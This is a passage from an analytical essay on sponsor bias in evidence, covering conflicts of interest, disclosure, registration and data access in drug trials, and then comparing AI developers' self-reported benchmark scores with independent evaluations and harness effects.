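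In a 2019 Cochrane review, Camilla Hansen and colleagues combined studies that compared systematic reviews with and without financial conflicts of interest. The reviews with conflicts were about twice as likely to reach favourable conclusions (risk ratio 1.98, 95% confidence interval 1.26 to 3.11) and tended to have poorer methods. The researchers could not tell whether the numerical results also differed.

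The evidence on guidelines is weaker. Camilla Nejstgaard and colleagues reported in 2020 that guidelines with conflicts of interest were 1.26 times as likely to recommend a drug or device as those without, but the confidence interval, 0.93 to 1.69, is consistent with no difference. They found similar ratios for narrative reviews and advisory committee reports, and a higher but very uncertain ratio for opinion pieces. When they combined all four kinds of document, the ratio was 1.26, with an interval from 1.09 to 1.44. A guideline panel usually has many members, so a few with ties to a company may have less influence than the sole author of an editorial.

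In these surveys, funding is linked mainly to how reviewers describe their results. Readers can guard against this by looking at the pooled estimate and its interval and ignoring the final paragraph of the abstract. That doesn't protect them against bias in the trials themselves, which would affect a company's estimate and an independent one about equally. Similar estimates from the two groups are therefore not evidence that either is right.

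Surveys of published reviews also miss the analyses that companies never publish. Gøtzsche describes how the World Health Organization alerted GlaxoSmithKline in 2004 to heart problems in people taking its diabetes drug rosiglitazone. The company's meta-analysis confirmed the problem, and in 2006 the company sent it to the US and European regulators, who kept it confidential. Doctors learned of the risk in 2007, when independent researchers pooled 42 trials, 27 of them unpublished. The company's meta-analysis was sound, but nobody outside the company and the agencies could read it.

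### What meta-analyses tell readers about funding

A reader who wants to discount sponsored trials needs to know which trials in a meta-analysis had a sponsor. In 2011 Michelle Roseman and colleagues checked 29 meta-analyses of drug treatments, most of them from leading medical journals. Together these covered 509 trials. Only two of the meta-analyses reported who had funded the trials, and none reported whether the trials' authors had ties to industry. In seven of the meta-analyses, every trial had at least one declared conflict of interest, but only one of those seven reported the trials' funding.

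This survey is also the source of the figure that almost 70% of trials in meta-analyses have a conflict of interest, which *Conflict of Interest and the Principle of Total Evidence* cites. The figure applies only to trials whose reports named a funder. Of the 509 trials, 318 named one, and industry had paid for 219 of those (69%). Industry is known to have funded 43% of all 509 trials, but the true share could be as high as about 80%.

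Cochrane reviews did only slightly better. Roseman and colleagues examined 151 of them in 2012 and found that 46 (30%) reported the funding of at least some of the trials they included.

### What reviewers are now told to do

Casini and Landes complain that existing protocols for meta-analysis do not deal with conflicts of interest, but for Cochrane they cite a 2011 edition of its handbook, and its rules have since changed. Under a policy it introduced in 2020, companies with a stake in the subject cannot pay for a Cochrane review. The first and last authors must be free of relevant financial conflicts, as must at least two-thirds of the team, up from a majority under the old rule. These rules should help with the slanted conclusions that the surveys found, but they do not change what the trials report.

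Under Cochrane's standards, reviewers should record who paid for each trial and what interests its investigators declared. AMSTAR 2, a checklist for judging the quality of reviews, has had an item since 2017 on whether the reviewers reported the funding of the studies they included.

Sterne's side of the 2013 argument, that funding should not in itself count against a trial, has mostly prevailed. He led the development of RoB 2, the risk-of-bias tool that replaced the old one in 2019. Reviewers use it to judge a particular result from a trial under five headings: randomisation, departures from the intended treatment, missing data, measurement of the outcome, and selection of the reported result. It has no item for funding, and it lacks the old tool's optional heading for other biases, where some reviewers used to put funding.

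A reviewer who applied RoB 2 to the heart attack results in VIGOR might find little wrong. The trial was randomised and blinded, and an outside committee judged the events. Under the last heading, the reviewer checks whether the researchers analysed the data according to a plan fixed in advance, and Merck said it had specified the early cut-off for heart events beforehand. The lack of a placebo group would not count as a bias, because reviewers use the tool to judge whether a comparison is accurate, not whether it is the right one to make.

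Sterne had also wanted a tool for whole meta-analyses, to deal with missing results. He, Matthew Page and other colleagues published one, called ROB-ME, in 2023. Reviewers list the trials they know about, identify those with no available result for the outcome in question, and ask whether the result is likely to be missing because of what it showed. The method works only for trials that reviewers know exist.

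TACIT, the tool for conflicts of interest in trials, is a compromise between Sterne's position and Bero's. Reviewers look at who funded a trial, what interests the investigators had, and how far the people with an interest controlled the design, analysis and writing. They then decide whether there is a "notable concern". If there is, they look harder for selective reporting within the trial, missing results, and design choices, such as a weak comparator, that might explain why its findings differ from other trials'. The concern does not lower the trial's rating by itself. Reviewers will find this process easier as more trial authors follow the 2025 CONSORT guideline and describe the funder's role.

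If TACIT had existed in 2001, reviewers would probably have raised a concern about every trial of rofecoxib, because Merck had sponsored them all. They could not have known from that concern alone which results to distrust. It could have led them to check the FDA's files, which already recorded the three missing heart attacks, but they would not have found the six unpublished trials there, because those emerged only in the lawsuits.

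## Do disclosure, registration and data access repair the evidence?

Outsiders learned much of what they know about the Vioxx trials because a court made Merck hand over its documents. Journals and governments have tried to give readers more information without a lawsuit, while still letting sponsors test their own products. Researchers declare who paid them, register trials before starting them and sometimes let outsiders see the data.

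### Advisers who must disclose a conflict

Readers need to know about authors' interests to discount for bias. But declaring those interests helps only if authors don't respond by slanting their reports further and readers correct by roughly the right amount. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested both assumptions using jars of coins.

Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, describes the experiment in detail. The 147 students were either advisers or estimators. Advisers examined each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion and guessed the value, earning more the closer they came. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. The others earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and a note in large type revealed this to half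 of those groups. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| Average | No conflict | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosing the conflict raised the average suggestion by $4, but the gap between suggestion and guess grew by only about $2.50, and that increase could have been due to chance (P = 0.11). Estimators therefore made larger errors when they knew about the conflict than when they didn't.

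Cain and his co-authors offer two explanations for the advisers' behaviour, which *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined further. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect people to discount their advice (strategic exaggeration), or they may feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned (moral licensing).

In the coin experiment, most people undervalued the jars, so inflated advice pushed the average guess towards the truth. Under disclosure the average was almost exactly right, but individual errors were larger because the guesses varied more. Cain's second experiment avoided this problem by asking 261 people about four houses that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000, those with a hidden conflict $236,000 and those with a disclosed one $255,000. This time estimators discounted the advice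 significantly and in the right direction, but disclosure affected people's earnings much as it had in the coin experiment.

Disclosure reduced bias when advisers could refuse the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) first repeated the earlier finding that disclosure increases bias, using 97 pairs who had to estimate the number of filled dots in a grid. Advisers overstated the number by an average of 92 dots with disclosure and 29 without. They then let new advisers choose between a conflicted payment and one that rewarded accuracy. With disclosure, 33% took the conflicted payment, compared with 63% without it. The average overstatement was 8 dots with disclosure and 62 without.

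This is good news about academics, who can turn down a consulting fee so that they have nothing to declare, but it doesn't help with the sponsor, because a company will always have an interest in its own drug.

Other experiments have found that disclosure reduces bias even when the conflict is unavoidable. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to detect. In one, feedback showed listeners that their adviser had given a figure outside the range he knew to be possible. In another, listeners could have an adviser punished, and the system always identified bad advice. A doctor paid by a drug company, by contrast, may sincerely believe that its drug is best for her patient, and nobody can prove otherwise. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but the objection is fair. It also suggests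 that disclosure would work better if readers could check what they were told.

None of these experiments involved a drug company. Medical journals have routinely published funding statements for years, but nobody knows whether these statements lead companies to exaggerate more.

### Doctors and peer reviewers as discounters

The evidence is better on how medical readers respond to a declaration. Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues tested this in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), an experiment that came up in the dispute over Rosenbaum's essays. They approached 503 specialists in internal medicine, and 269 responded. Each read abstracts describing trials of fictitious drugs, with high, medium or low rigour. The abstracts named a company as the funder, named the NIH or did not mention funding.

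The doctors were more willing to prescribe a drug when its trial was more rigorous. Compared with a medium-rigour trial, the odds of being willing were 0.64 times as high after a low-rigour trial and about three times as high after a high-rigour one. When a company was named as the funder, the odds were 0.68 times as high as when funding wasn't mentioned. This reduction was similar for rigorous and weak trials. MDedge reported it as "32% less likely", which confuses odds with probability.

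According to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012), this concerned Kesselheim and colleagues, who thought a trial's credibility should depend primarily on its rigour. But going from a medium-rigour to a high-rigour trial changed the doctors' answers much more than naming a company did. Discounting good and bad trials alike is also not clearly a mistake. In the earlier worked example based on Casini and Landes's model, the weaker form of sponsor influence reduced the Bayes factor by about 40% at both levels of quality.

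It is less certain that doctors would discount industry-funded trials at work. As NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) points out, the participants knew that the trials were invented and that the study was about funding. Two other randomised experiments found little or no discounting. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* found no evidence that these statements had a large effect on general practitioners' confidence in a trial's conclusions. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Dutch psychiatrists judged a trial of a fictitious antipsychotic about equally reliable and relevant whether or not they learned that industry had paid for it. Psychiatrists who saw drug company representatives or took company money found the trial more credible, so a reader's own ties may matter as well as the author's.

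The most realistic test took place at a working journal, the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*, randomly assigned the journal's reviewers to see or not see authors' conflict-of-interest declarations. Over nearly four years, 838 reviewers assessed 1,480 manuscripts. The main comparison used the 888 manuscripts that had at least one reviewer from each group.

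Reviewers who saw the declarations gave an average rating of 2.74 on a scale from 1 to 5, and those who did not gave 2.70, a difference of 0.04 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.14). For the 319 manuscripts with a declared conflict, the difference was 0.11 (−0.05 to 0.26), so seeing the declarations if anything raised the ratings. Editors at the journal had said that they would need a difference of about 0.4 to change their decision, and both intervals exclude a reduction of more than 0.05. Yet the reviewers said that conflicts of interest were important, and they were confident that they could correct for them.

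One weakness is that the journal's form counted many things as conflicts, including government grants, and only 115 of the manuscripts with a declared conflict had commercial funding. For those, the difference was 0.03 (interval −0.24 to 0.30), so reviewers may have marked them down slightly. A supporter of the methods-only view could also argue that the reviewers were right, since they had the whole manuscript and could judge the methods themselves, but that is not what the reviewers thought they were doing. John and colleagues note that nobody had told the reviewers how to respond to a conflict, whether by recommending rejection, checking the methods more closely or asking for another opinion.

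Readers discount sponsored studies when an experiment draws their attention to funding, but otherwise do so little or not at all. These results are discouraging about individual readers, but they don't undermine the principle of discounting. A statistician who adds a bias term to a meta-analysis can at least state its size and test whether the conclusion depends on it. This requires authors to declare their funding, so disclosure is worth having even if most readers ignore it.

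### What registration requires

A trial registry is a public database in which researchers describe a trial, including its main outcome, before they have results. In 2005, the journals in the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, including *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, made registration a condition of publication. Researchers who began a trial after 1 July that year had to register it before enrolling the first patient.

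A US law passed in 2007 required sponsors to release results, which the editors' rule had not. It covers most trials of drugs and devices that the FDA regulates, apart from those in the earliest phase. Sponsors must register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and post summary results, including serious side effects, normally within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. They can delay posting results in some cases, for example while they seek approval for a new drug.

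Readers can infer that a missing result was bad only if they know that someone ran the trial, and registration gives them that information. Registration also limits the choice of outcomes, because a company that has named its main outcome in advance can't present the best of many results as the planned one without contradicting the registry.

### Kaplan and Irvin's comparison of heart trials

A 2015 comparison by Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin seems to show the effect of registration. It covered 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, 2 (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials in advance but none of the earlier ones.

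The drop is too large to attribute to chance, but other things changed besides registration. By 2000 many heart patients were already taking statins and other effective drugs, so a new treatment had less benefit to add. Researchers may also have tested the most promising ideas first. Registration began for all the trials at about the same time, so the comparison can't separate its effect from the effects of other changes in those years.

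Kaplan and Irvin ruled out some explanations. The share of trials with a placebo group had not changed, and trials with some industry money were no more likely to be positive than the rest. They also found that 12 of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on a measure of heart health other than the main outcome. If investigators had been free to present that measure as the main result, about half of the later trials would have looked successful, which is close to the earlier rate. This supports the idea that registration mattered, though it doesn't show that the earlier investigators had switched outcomes.

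Because these trials were mainly publicly funded, the comparison suggests that researchers can take advantage of flexible outcomes even without a sponsor who wants a particular answer, but it is weak evidence about how well registration restrains companies. The antidepressant trials in the FDA's files are more direct evidence of that, and for those trials the gap between the files and what journals published narrowed but did not close.

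### Late results and switched outcomes

Before these rules, much of the evidence on new drugs was never published in a journal. McGauran and colleagues cite a study of more than 900 trials that supported 90 newly approved drugs. Only 43% of the trials had been published.

The 2007 law has improved access to results, but many sponsors have not complied with it. In 2020, Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre reported on 4,209 trials whose results were due under the law. Sponsors had posted results for 64% of them, and for 41% on time. The odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for companies as for universities and hospitals. Goldacre and colleagues had found a larger gap in Europe in 2018, where commercial sponsors had posted results for 68% of the trials whose results were due and non-commercial sponsors for 11%.

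So companies are not the worst offenders, perhaps because they have staff for the paperwork and more to lose from a dispute with a regulator. But a company needs to hide only the trials with unfavourable results, and a high average reporting rate doesn't show which trials are missing. The FDA can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day, but it had not fined anyone when DeVito and colleagues published their count. It sent its first formal notice of non-compliance in 2021.

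Registering outcomes works only if someone compares the article with the registry. Goldacre and colleagues did so for 67 trials published in five leading medical journals over a few weeks in 2015 and 2016. In 58 of them, they found discrepancies serious enough to justify a letter to the editor. On average, researchers correctly reported 76% of the main outcomes they had specified in advance, and added about five new outcomes per trial without saying so. The journals published 23 of the 58 letters. All five journals had endorsed guidelines against such discrepancies, but their editors had evidently not checked the articles against the registry.

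### Study 329

Registries hold summaries of trials. For each trial, a company also writes a clinical study report for regulators, which can run to thousands of pages, and keeps case report forms, the records that staff fill in for each patient. Outsiders have often struggled to obtain these documents. Gøtzsche and a colleague asked the European Medicines Agency for the reports on two anti-obesity drugs and got them after three years and a complaint to the European ombudsman. The agency had argued that release would harm commercial interests, but the ombudsman read the files and found no commercially confidential information in them.

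The best-known reanalysis is of Study 329, which assigned 275 depressed teenagers to paroxetine, imipramine (an older antidepressant) or a placebo for eight weeks. Martin Keller and colleagues reported the trial in 2001, concluding that paroxetine was effective and calling it "generally well tolerated" in adolescents. GlaxoSmithKline published only this trial out of at least five in paediatric patients.

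Neither of the two main outcomes in the trial's protocol supported that conclusion. About 67% of patients on paroxetine and 55% of those on placebo met the protocol's definition of response, but the difference was not significant. The article emphasised other measures, such as remission (63% against 46%). Jon Jureidini and colleagues later used documents from a lawsuit to show that the company had tested at least 27 outcomes, of which 4 were favourable.

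In 2004 the Attorney General of New York accused GlaxoSmithKline of fraud for concealing paroxetine's harms, and the settlement required the company to post its trial results. Joanna Le Noury, Jureidini and others obtained the study report and later the case report forms, and published a new analysis in 2015. Depression scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo. The difference of 1.6 points could easily be due to chance (P = 0.20 across the three groups) and was well below the 4 points that the trial's planners had considered important.

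The figures on benefit had not changed much, since a careful reader of the protocol could have seen the problem in 2001. The figures on harm had:

| Harms on paroxetine | 2001 article | 2015 reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| All adverse events | 265 | 481 |
| Patients with suicidal or self-injuring behaviour | 5, recorded as "emotional lability" | 11 |

No reader of the article could have found these extra events. Even the company's study report listed only 338 adverse events, so the reanalysts needed the individual patient records. They had to read these through a remote connection on a single screen, and because there were about 77,000 pages, they checked the forms of only a third of the patients.

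The reanalysts also used their own judgment to decide which events to count as suicidal, and two of them had worked for people suing the company. But they published their coding so that others could check it.

### Tamiflu

The published evidence for Tamiflu (oseltamivir), Roche's influenza drug, consisted mostly of a summary. In 2003 Laurent Kaiser and colleagues pooled ten company trials and reported that, among people with confirmed influenza, the drug cut chest complications needing antibiotics by 55% and hospital admissions by 59%. Eight of the ten trials had not been published in full. Cochrane's reviewers relied on this analysis until 2009, when the Japanese paediatrician Keiji Hayashi pointed out that nobody could check it.

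Governments were stockpiling Tamiflu by then, and Britain alone spent £424 million. According to Gøtzsche, the European regulator stated in its product information that the drug reduced complications, whereas the FDA stated on the label that nobody had shown this.

Roche released its full study reports on Tamiflu in 2013 after a long public campaign. Tom Jefferson and colleagues used them instead of journal articles for a 2014 Cochrane review of 20 trials. In adults, the drug shortened symptoms by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3. About one extra person vomited for every 22 treated. The reviewers found no clear effect on hospital admissions (a difference of 0.15 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −0.78 to 0.91). Fewer patients on the drug reported pneumonia, but this benefit disappeared in the trials that used a detailed form to diagnose it.

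The full reports removed the main reason for the stockpiles, but they did not prove that the drug failed to prevent complications. Only one or two in 100 patients on placebo were admitted to hospital, so the confidence interval is wide enough to include a large proportional reduction in admissions.

The disagreement continued in 2015, when Joanna Dobson and colleagues, using grant money from Roche, analysed individual patients' data from nine trials and found that the drug reduced admissions by 63% among patients with confirmed influenza. Jefferson's group had counted everyone treated, because doctors often prescribe the drug without a test and because the drug might affect the antibodies that the trials used to confirm infection. In 2023 Ryan Hanula and colleagues pooled 15 trials, again counting only patients with confirmed influenza, and found no clear reduction in admissions. Critics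 can now argue about these choices in public, which they could not do when they had only the company's summary.

Before the independent reviewers had the full reports, they advised readers, as Gøtzsche quotes them, to "regard any industry sponsored trial published in journals as marketing, unless proved otherwise". The drug did have a small effect on symptoms, so a reader who took this advice to mean that it did nothing would have been wrong.

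Reanalysis can also mislead. Gøtzsche describes how Thomas Marciniak, an FDA scientist, examined 549 patients' files from a company trial of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone. The company had reported no difference in heart risk, but Marciniak found missing heart problems, and the omissions favoured rosiglitazone by four to one. Writing in 2011, Gøtzsche treated this finding as settled. A team at Duke University later reassessed the trial's events in a review that the FDA required and the company paid for, and got results close to the original ones. The FDA lifted most of its restrictions on the drug in 2013.

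### Which stages the remedies reach

| Stage | Disclosure | Registration | Data access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question, comparator and dose | A reason to look for a slant | The plan becomes public but stays the sponsor's | No effect |
| Recording and classifying events | No check | No check | A check, if patients' own records are available |
| Choosing outcomes and analyses | No check | Changes are visible if the entry is specific | Outsiders can repeat the analysis |
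| Deciding what to publish | No check | Missing trials are visible | The missing results are available |
| Describing the results | A warning that readers often ignore | Readers can see which outcome was meant to be the main one | Readers can compare the wording with the data |

Merck disclosed its part in VIGOR in the original article, but the digest for family doctors still didn't mention the heart attacks. The 2007 law would also have required the company to post a table of serious side effects, which would probably have included the three missing cases. With access to data from the Alzheimer's trials, outsiders could have found the excess deaths years before the lawsuits.

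But releasing more of Merck's documents could not have given VIGOR a placebo group. Finding out how much of the difference in heart attacks was due to naproxen required a different trial. Disclosure, registration and data access all leave the sponsor to decide whether to run such a trial, unless a regulator or public funder steps in.

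## How reliable are AI developers' reports of their own test results?

Companies that develop AI models also test them and publish the results. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others usually put the headline scores in a blog post and the details in a *system card*, a document describing how a model performed and what risks the company found. Most scores come from *benchmarks*, fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Researchers call testing by the developer *first-party evaluation* and testing by anyone else *third-party evaluation*. Buyers and regulators often rely on first-party scores, partly because, as Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues point out in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), using a published score requires no computation.

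A developer can influence the evidence at much the same stages as a drug company:

| Stage | Drug trials | Developers' tests of AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the comparator | A rival drug at an unsuitable dose | A rival model's score from a different test set-up |
| Choosing the outcome | The best of several symptom scales | The best of many benchmarks |
| Running the test | Deciding whether a chest pain counts as a heart attack | Choosing the prompt, the software and how long the model may work |
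| Handling missing data | Patients who drop out | Tasks that fail to run |
| Publishing | Trials that stay in the files | Runs, settings and model versions that nobody outside hears about |

Reported results are much easier to check in AI than in medicine, because once a company sells access to a model, outsiders can give it the same public test questions within days. A developer that invented a score would probably be caught. But a drug company must register most of its trials, while an AI developer can run a test a hundred times without telling anyone.

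### Epoch AI's check on a science test

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared developers' scores with its own on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. It took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers, all released between 2023 and 2025:

| Model | Reported score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
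| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

Epoch found no significant difference for any model and concluded that systematic overstatement is rare. The eight models also rank in the same order in both columns, whereas in the antipsychotic trials the winner depended on the sponsor.

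The comparison is consistent with a small bias. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used one from an outside evaluator the company had endorsed. Of the seven scores that developers reported themselves, six were higher than Epoch's, and the average difference was 1.1 points. If each score were equally likely to be higher or lower than Epoch's, six or more of the seven would be higher about 6% of the time.

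Epoch tested each model separately, and a score had to differ by about 4 to 6 points for the difference to count as significant. If every developer overstated its scores by one or two points, such a test would almost always miss it. Averaging the seven differences, with Epoch's standard errors, gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.9 to 3.1 points. Developers might therefore report accurately on average, or overstate their scores by as much as three points. An overstatement that large would matter when comparing the top three models in the table, whose reported scores were within two points of one another.

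Epoch's standard errors are about the size expected from chance in drawing 198 questions. But Epoch and the developers used the same questions, so much of that chance variation affects both scores alike. Comparing the answers question by question would remove this shared variation and make differences between the scores easier to detect.

GPQA Diamond is also one of the easier tests to report accurately. The model picks one of four answers, a short program marks it, and anyone with access can repeat the test. A company has less to gain from exaggerating its score on this test than on one with more room for judgement.

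### Matched scores on more tests

*Close, But How Close?* (Donahue, 2026) covers 15 benchmarks and 194 cases in which a developer and an independent evaluator both scored the same model on the same test. The developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average. SPAR, the fellowship programme that supported the work, gives a 95% confidence interval of 3.51 to 6.55 and reports no significant difference between American and Chinese developers.

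This is the most direct evidence of something like a funding effect in AI, but it is weaker than the narrow interval suggests. According to the project's methods page, SPAR's *How We Built This*, a language model helped decide which names in different databases referred to the same model and whether the test conditions matched. If it paired a developer's score for a version that reasons at length with an outside score for a quicker version, the difference would have nothing to do with honesty. The project's own audit found 27 problems with the method, including a bias in which versions it selected.

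The methods page also presents a pair with a gap of 0.2 points as typical of the average gap, which is 25 times as large. Both figures could be right only if most pairs have gaps near 0.2 and a minority with very large gaps raise the average. In that case, readers need to know which tests produce the large gaps, and an average over all 15 doesn't show that.

When an outside tester's score differs from the developer's, the outside tester may be the one in error. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes how outside testers often reach a model through another company's servers, which may cut answers short or return errors that count as failures. These faults are worst for new models, when people most want an independent score. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported that scores on a test of customer-service agents differed by 23 points depending on which software interface the tester used.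 An outsider who chose the wrong interface would have made an accurate company score look greatly exaggerated.

### Scores with nothing to compare them with

Most published scores cannot be compared with another party's result for the same model and benchmark. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) assembled about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result.

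Results with a single source usually came from someone other than the developer, since many of the results come from leaderboards that test hundreds of models. Developers were the sole source for about 15% of results on tests of agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) and under 1% on safety benchmarks. But where the developer is the sole source, a reader is in the same position as a doctor whose only evidence on a drug is one trial from its manufacturer.

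When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5%, the threshold Reuel and colleagues chose, in 94 of 181 cases (51.9%). The figure includes developers' scores that were too low as well as those that were too high, and some of the disagreements may be between two outside testers. The threshold also does not account for chance. Epoch's scores for one model on GPQA Diamond ranged from 74% to 80% across different prompts and settings, and varied about as much when Epoch repeated the test without changing anything.

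The 51.9% also depends on a narrow choice of cases. Only 7.2% of the roughly 900 model-benchmark pairs with more than one reporting party crossed the threshold. The figures do not show that half of developers' scores are wrong.

Developers and outsiders differ most clearly in how much they disclose. For 180 pairs that both had reported, Reuel and colleagues checked whether the record gave basic settings, such as the *temperature* (how much randomness the model uses in choosing words) and the maximum length of an answer. Third parties' records contained 16.6% of this information and developers' contained none. Part of the gap may arise because the database imports many results from testing software that saves its settings automatically, whereas developers often put theirs in a footnote. Still, developers' records fell short of a low standard, since third parties' records also lacked most of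 this information. The database also had no link to a plan registered in advance for any of the 635 benchmarks.

### The harness as a choice of dose

Settings matter most when a model has to do a long task. The model then needs a *harness*, the software that gives it instructions and tools, tracks its work and submits its answer for scoring. Epoch found that changing the harness alone moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, by up to 11 points, and another model's by up to 15. Those shifts are several times the average gap on GPQA Diamond.

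The largest recent example is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, it scored 62.7% with the test's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's memory of its work. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected mainly to this difference. The ARC Prize Foundation, which created the test, produced both scores itself, and OpenAI's own figure of 99.99% agreed with the higher one.

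Anyone checking whether OpenAI reported its score accurately would therefore find almost nothing wrong. Someone comparing Astra with rivals should use 62.7%, because the other models ran under the same conditions, while someone who plans to use Astra with OpenAI's features has some reason to look at 99.9%. A company that prints only the higher figure next to its rivals' standard scores is making the same kind of unfair comparison as drug companies did when they tested their own antipsychotics at the best dose and the competitor's at a poor one.

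In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that Epoch had written with OpenAI's funding. The released version scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. Both scores could be accurate, because the released o3 was a different model from the one announced, Epoch used a newer set of problems, and OpenAI may have let its version compute for longer. But customers could only buy the model that scored about 10%. Astra now scores 97.6% on the hardest part of a revised FrontierMath, so both o3 scores are out of date.

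In the other case, The Decoder reported that o1, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 48.9% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified in OpenAI's tests and about 30% in an outside researcher's. OpenAI's harness led the model through fixed steps, whereas the researcher's gave it more freedom.

Smaller choices can also add up to a bias. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examined embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that a computer can search it by meaning. The researchers tested the models with many reasonable wordings of the instructions, and most models' published scores were above the median of the resulting scores. These differences therefore tended to favour the developer, whereas the disagreements in *Evaluation Cards* had no consistent direction. The researchers compare this to picking the best of several statistical analyses, and note that a developer may do it innocently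 by reporting the wording that worked best during development.

Tasks that fail to run leave missing data, as do patients who drop out of a trial. OpenAI tested o3 and a smaller model on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because it had trouble running the rest. If a model solved 70% of the 477, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how it would have done on the missing 23. Technical trouble is a plausible reason for leaving problems out, and OpenAI disclosed the number, so readers can calculate this range. But the range is still wider than many of the gaps between leading models.

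### Choosing the comparison

A score impresses readers mainly when it is higher than a competitor's, and the developer also chooses which competing scores to print beside it. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, it reported 88.7% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, using a prompt that told the model to reason step by step. It had not used this method for the rival models in the chart. According to Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, GPT-4o scored 87.2% with the rivals' method. OpenAI disclosed the difference in a caption, so a careful reader could have corrected for it.

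Many developers don't rerun their competitors' models. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined technical reports on 40 models that anyone can download. For eight of them, the developers had rerun the competing models under a single set-up, while for 22 they had copied some or all of the competitors' scores from other reports. Copying is sometimes unavoidable, but it leaves readers unable to tell whether a difference in scores comes from the models or from how they were tested. Only eight of the reports included any evaluation by a third party.

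Copied scores can also change. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page on which OpenAI announced Astra. The reported rate at which Astra made things up on an internal test fell from 4.2% to 2% within hours and was back at 4.2% by the next day. On FrontierMath, the score listed for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%, while Astra's stayed the same. Other changes helped Anthropic, whose models' listed scores on a medical test rose by about two points.

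OpenAI said that most tests have a few points of noise and that it had corrected the numbers to give its best estimate. Because it soon reversed several of the flattering changes, haste seems a better explanation than a plan to mislead. But readers could not have judged the corrections. Anka Reuel, who co-led *Evaluation Cards*, and another Stanford researcher told Forlini that the system card gave "barely any details about the evaluation" of made-up answers and did not even include the number of questions.

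The choice of benchmarks can affect how good an AI model looks, just as the choice of outcomes in a trial can affect how good a treatment looks. Live in the Future, a newsletter, describes an assessment of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 by CAISI, a US government body. The model looked competitive on the tests in its developer's own report, but on CAISI's wider set it trailed by as much as 33 points on one test of abstract reasoning. CAISI has an interest too, because the US government wants American models to lead. A reader can reasonably be suspicious of each side's choice of tests while accepting that both reported their scores correctly.

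Independent rankings also depend on such choices. The Next Web pointed out that Astra was five points behind Claude Fable 5.1 on an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from several benchmarks. After Artificial Analysis revised the index on 7 September, the two models tied for first place.

### Picking the best of many versions

Chatbot Arena publishes a ranking of AI models based on votes from visitors, who put a question to two unnamed models and pick the better answer. Singh and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies could enter several versions of a model privately and make public only the one that did best. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4.

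Trying many versions raises the best rating even if all of them are equally good, because the votes include luck. If k equally good versions have ratings with a standard error of s points, the expected rating of the best is

expected best = true rating + c × s

where c grows with k. It is 0 for one version, about 1.2 for five and about 2.0 for 27. With a standard error of 10 points, the best of 27 would look about 20 points better than it is. In practice the versions differ, so the winner is likely to be better than average as well as luckier. Further votes after release would remove the luck, provided that the company releases the version it tested.

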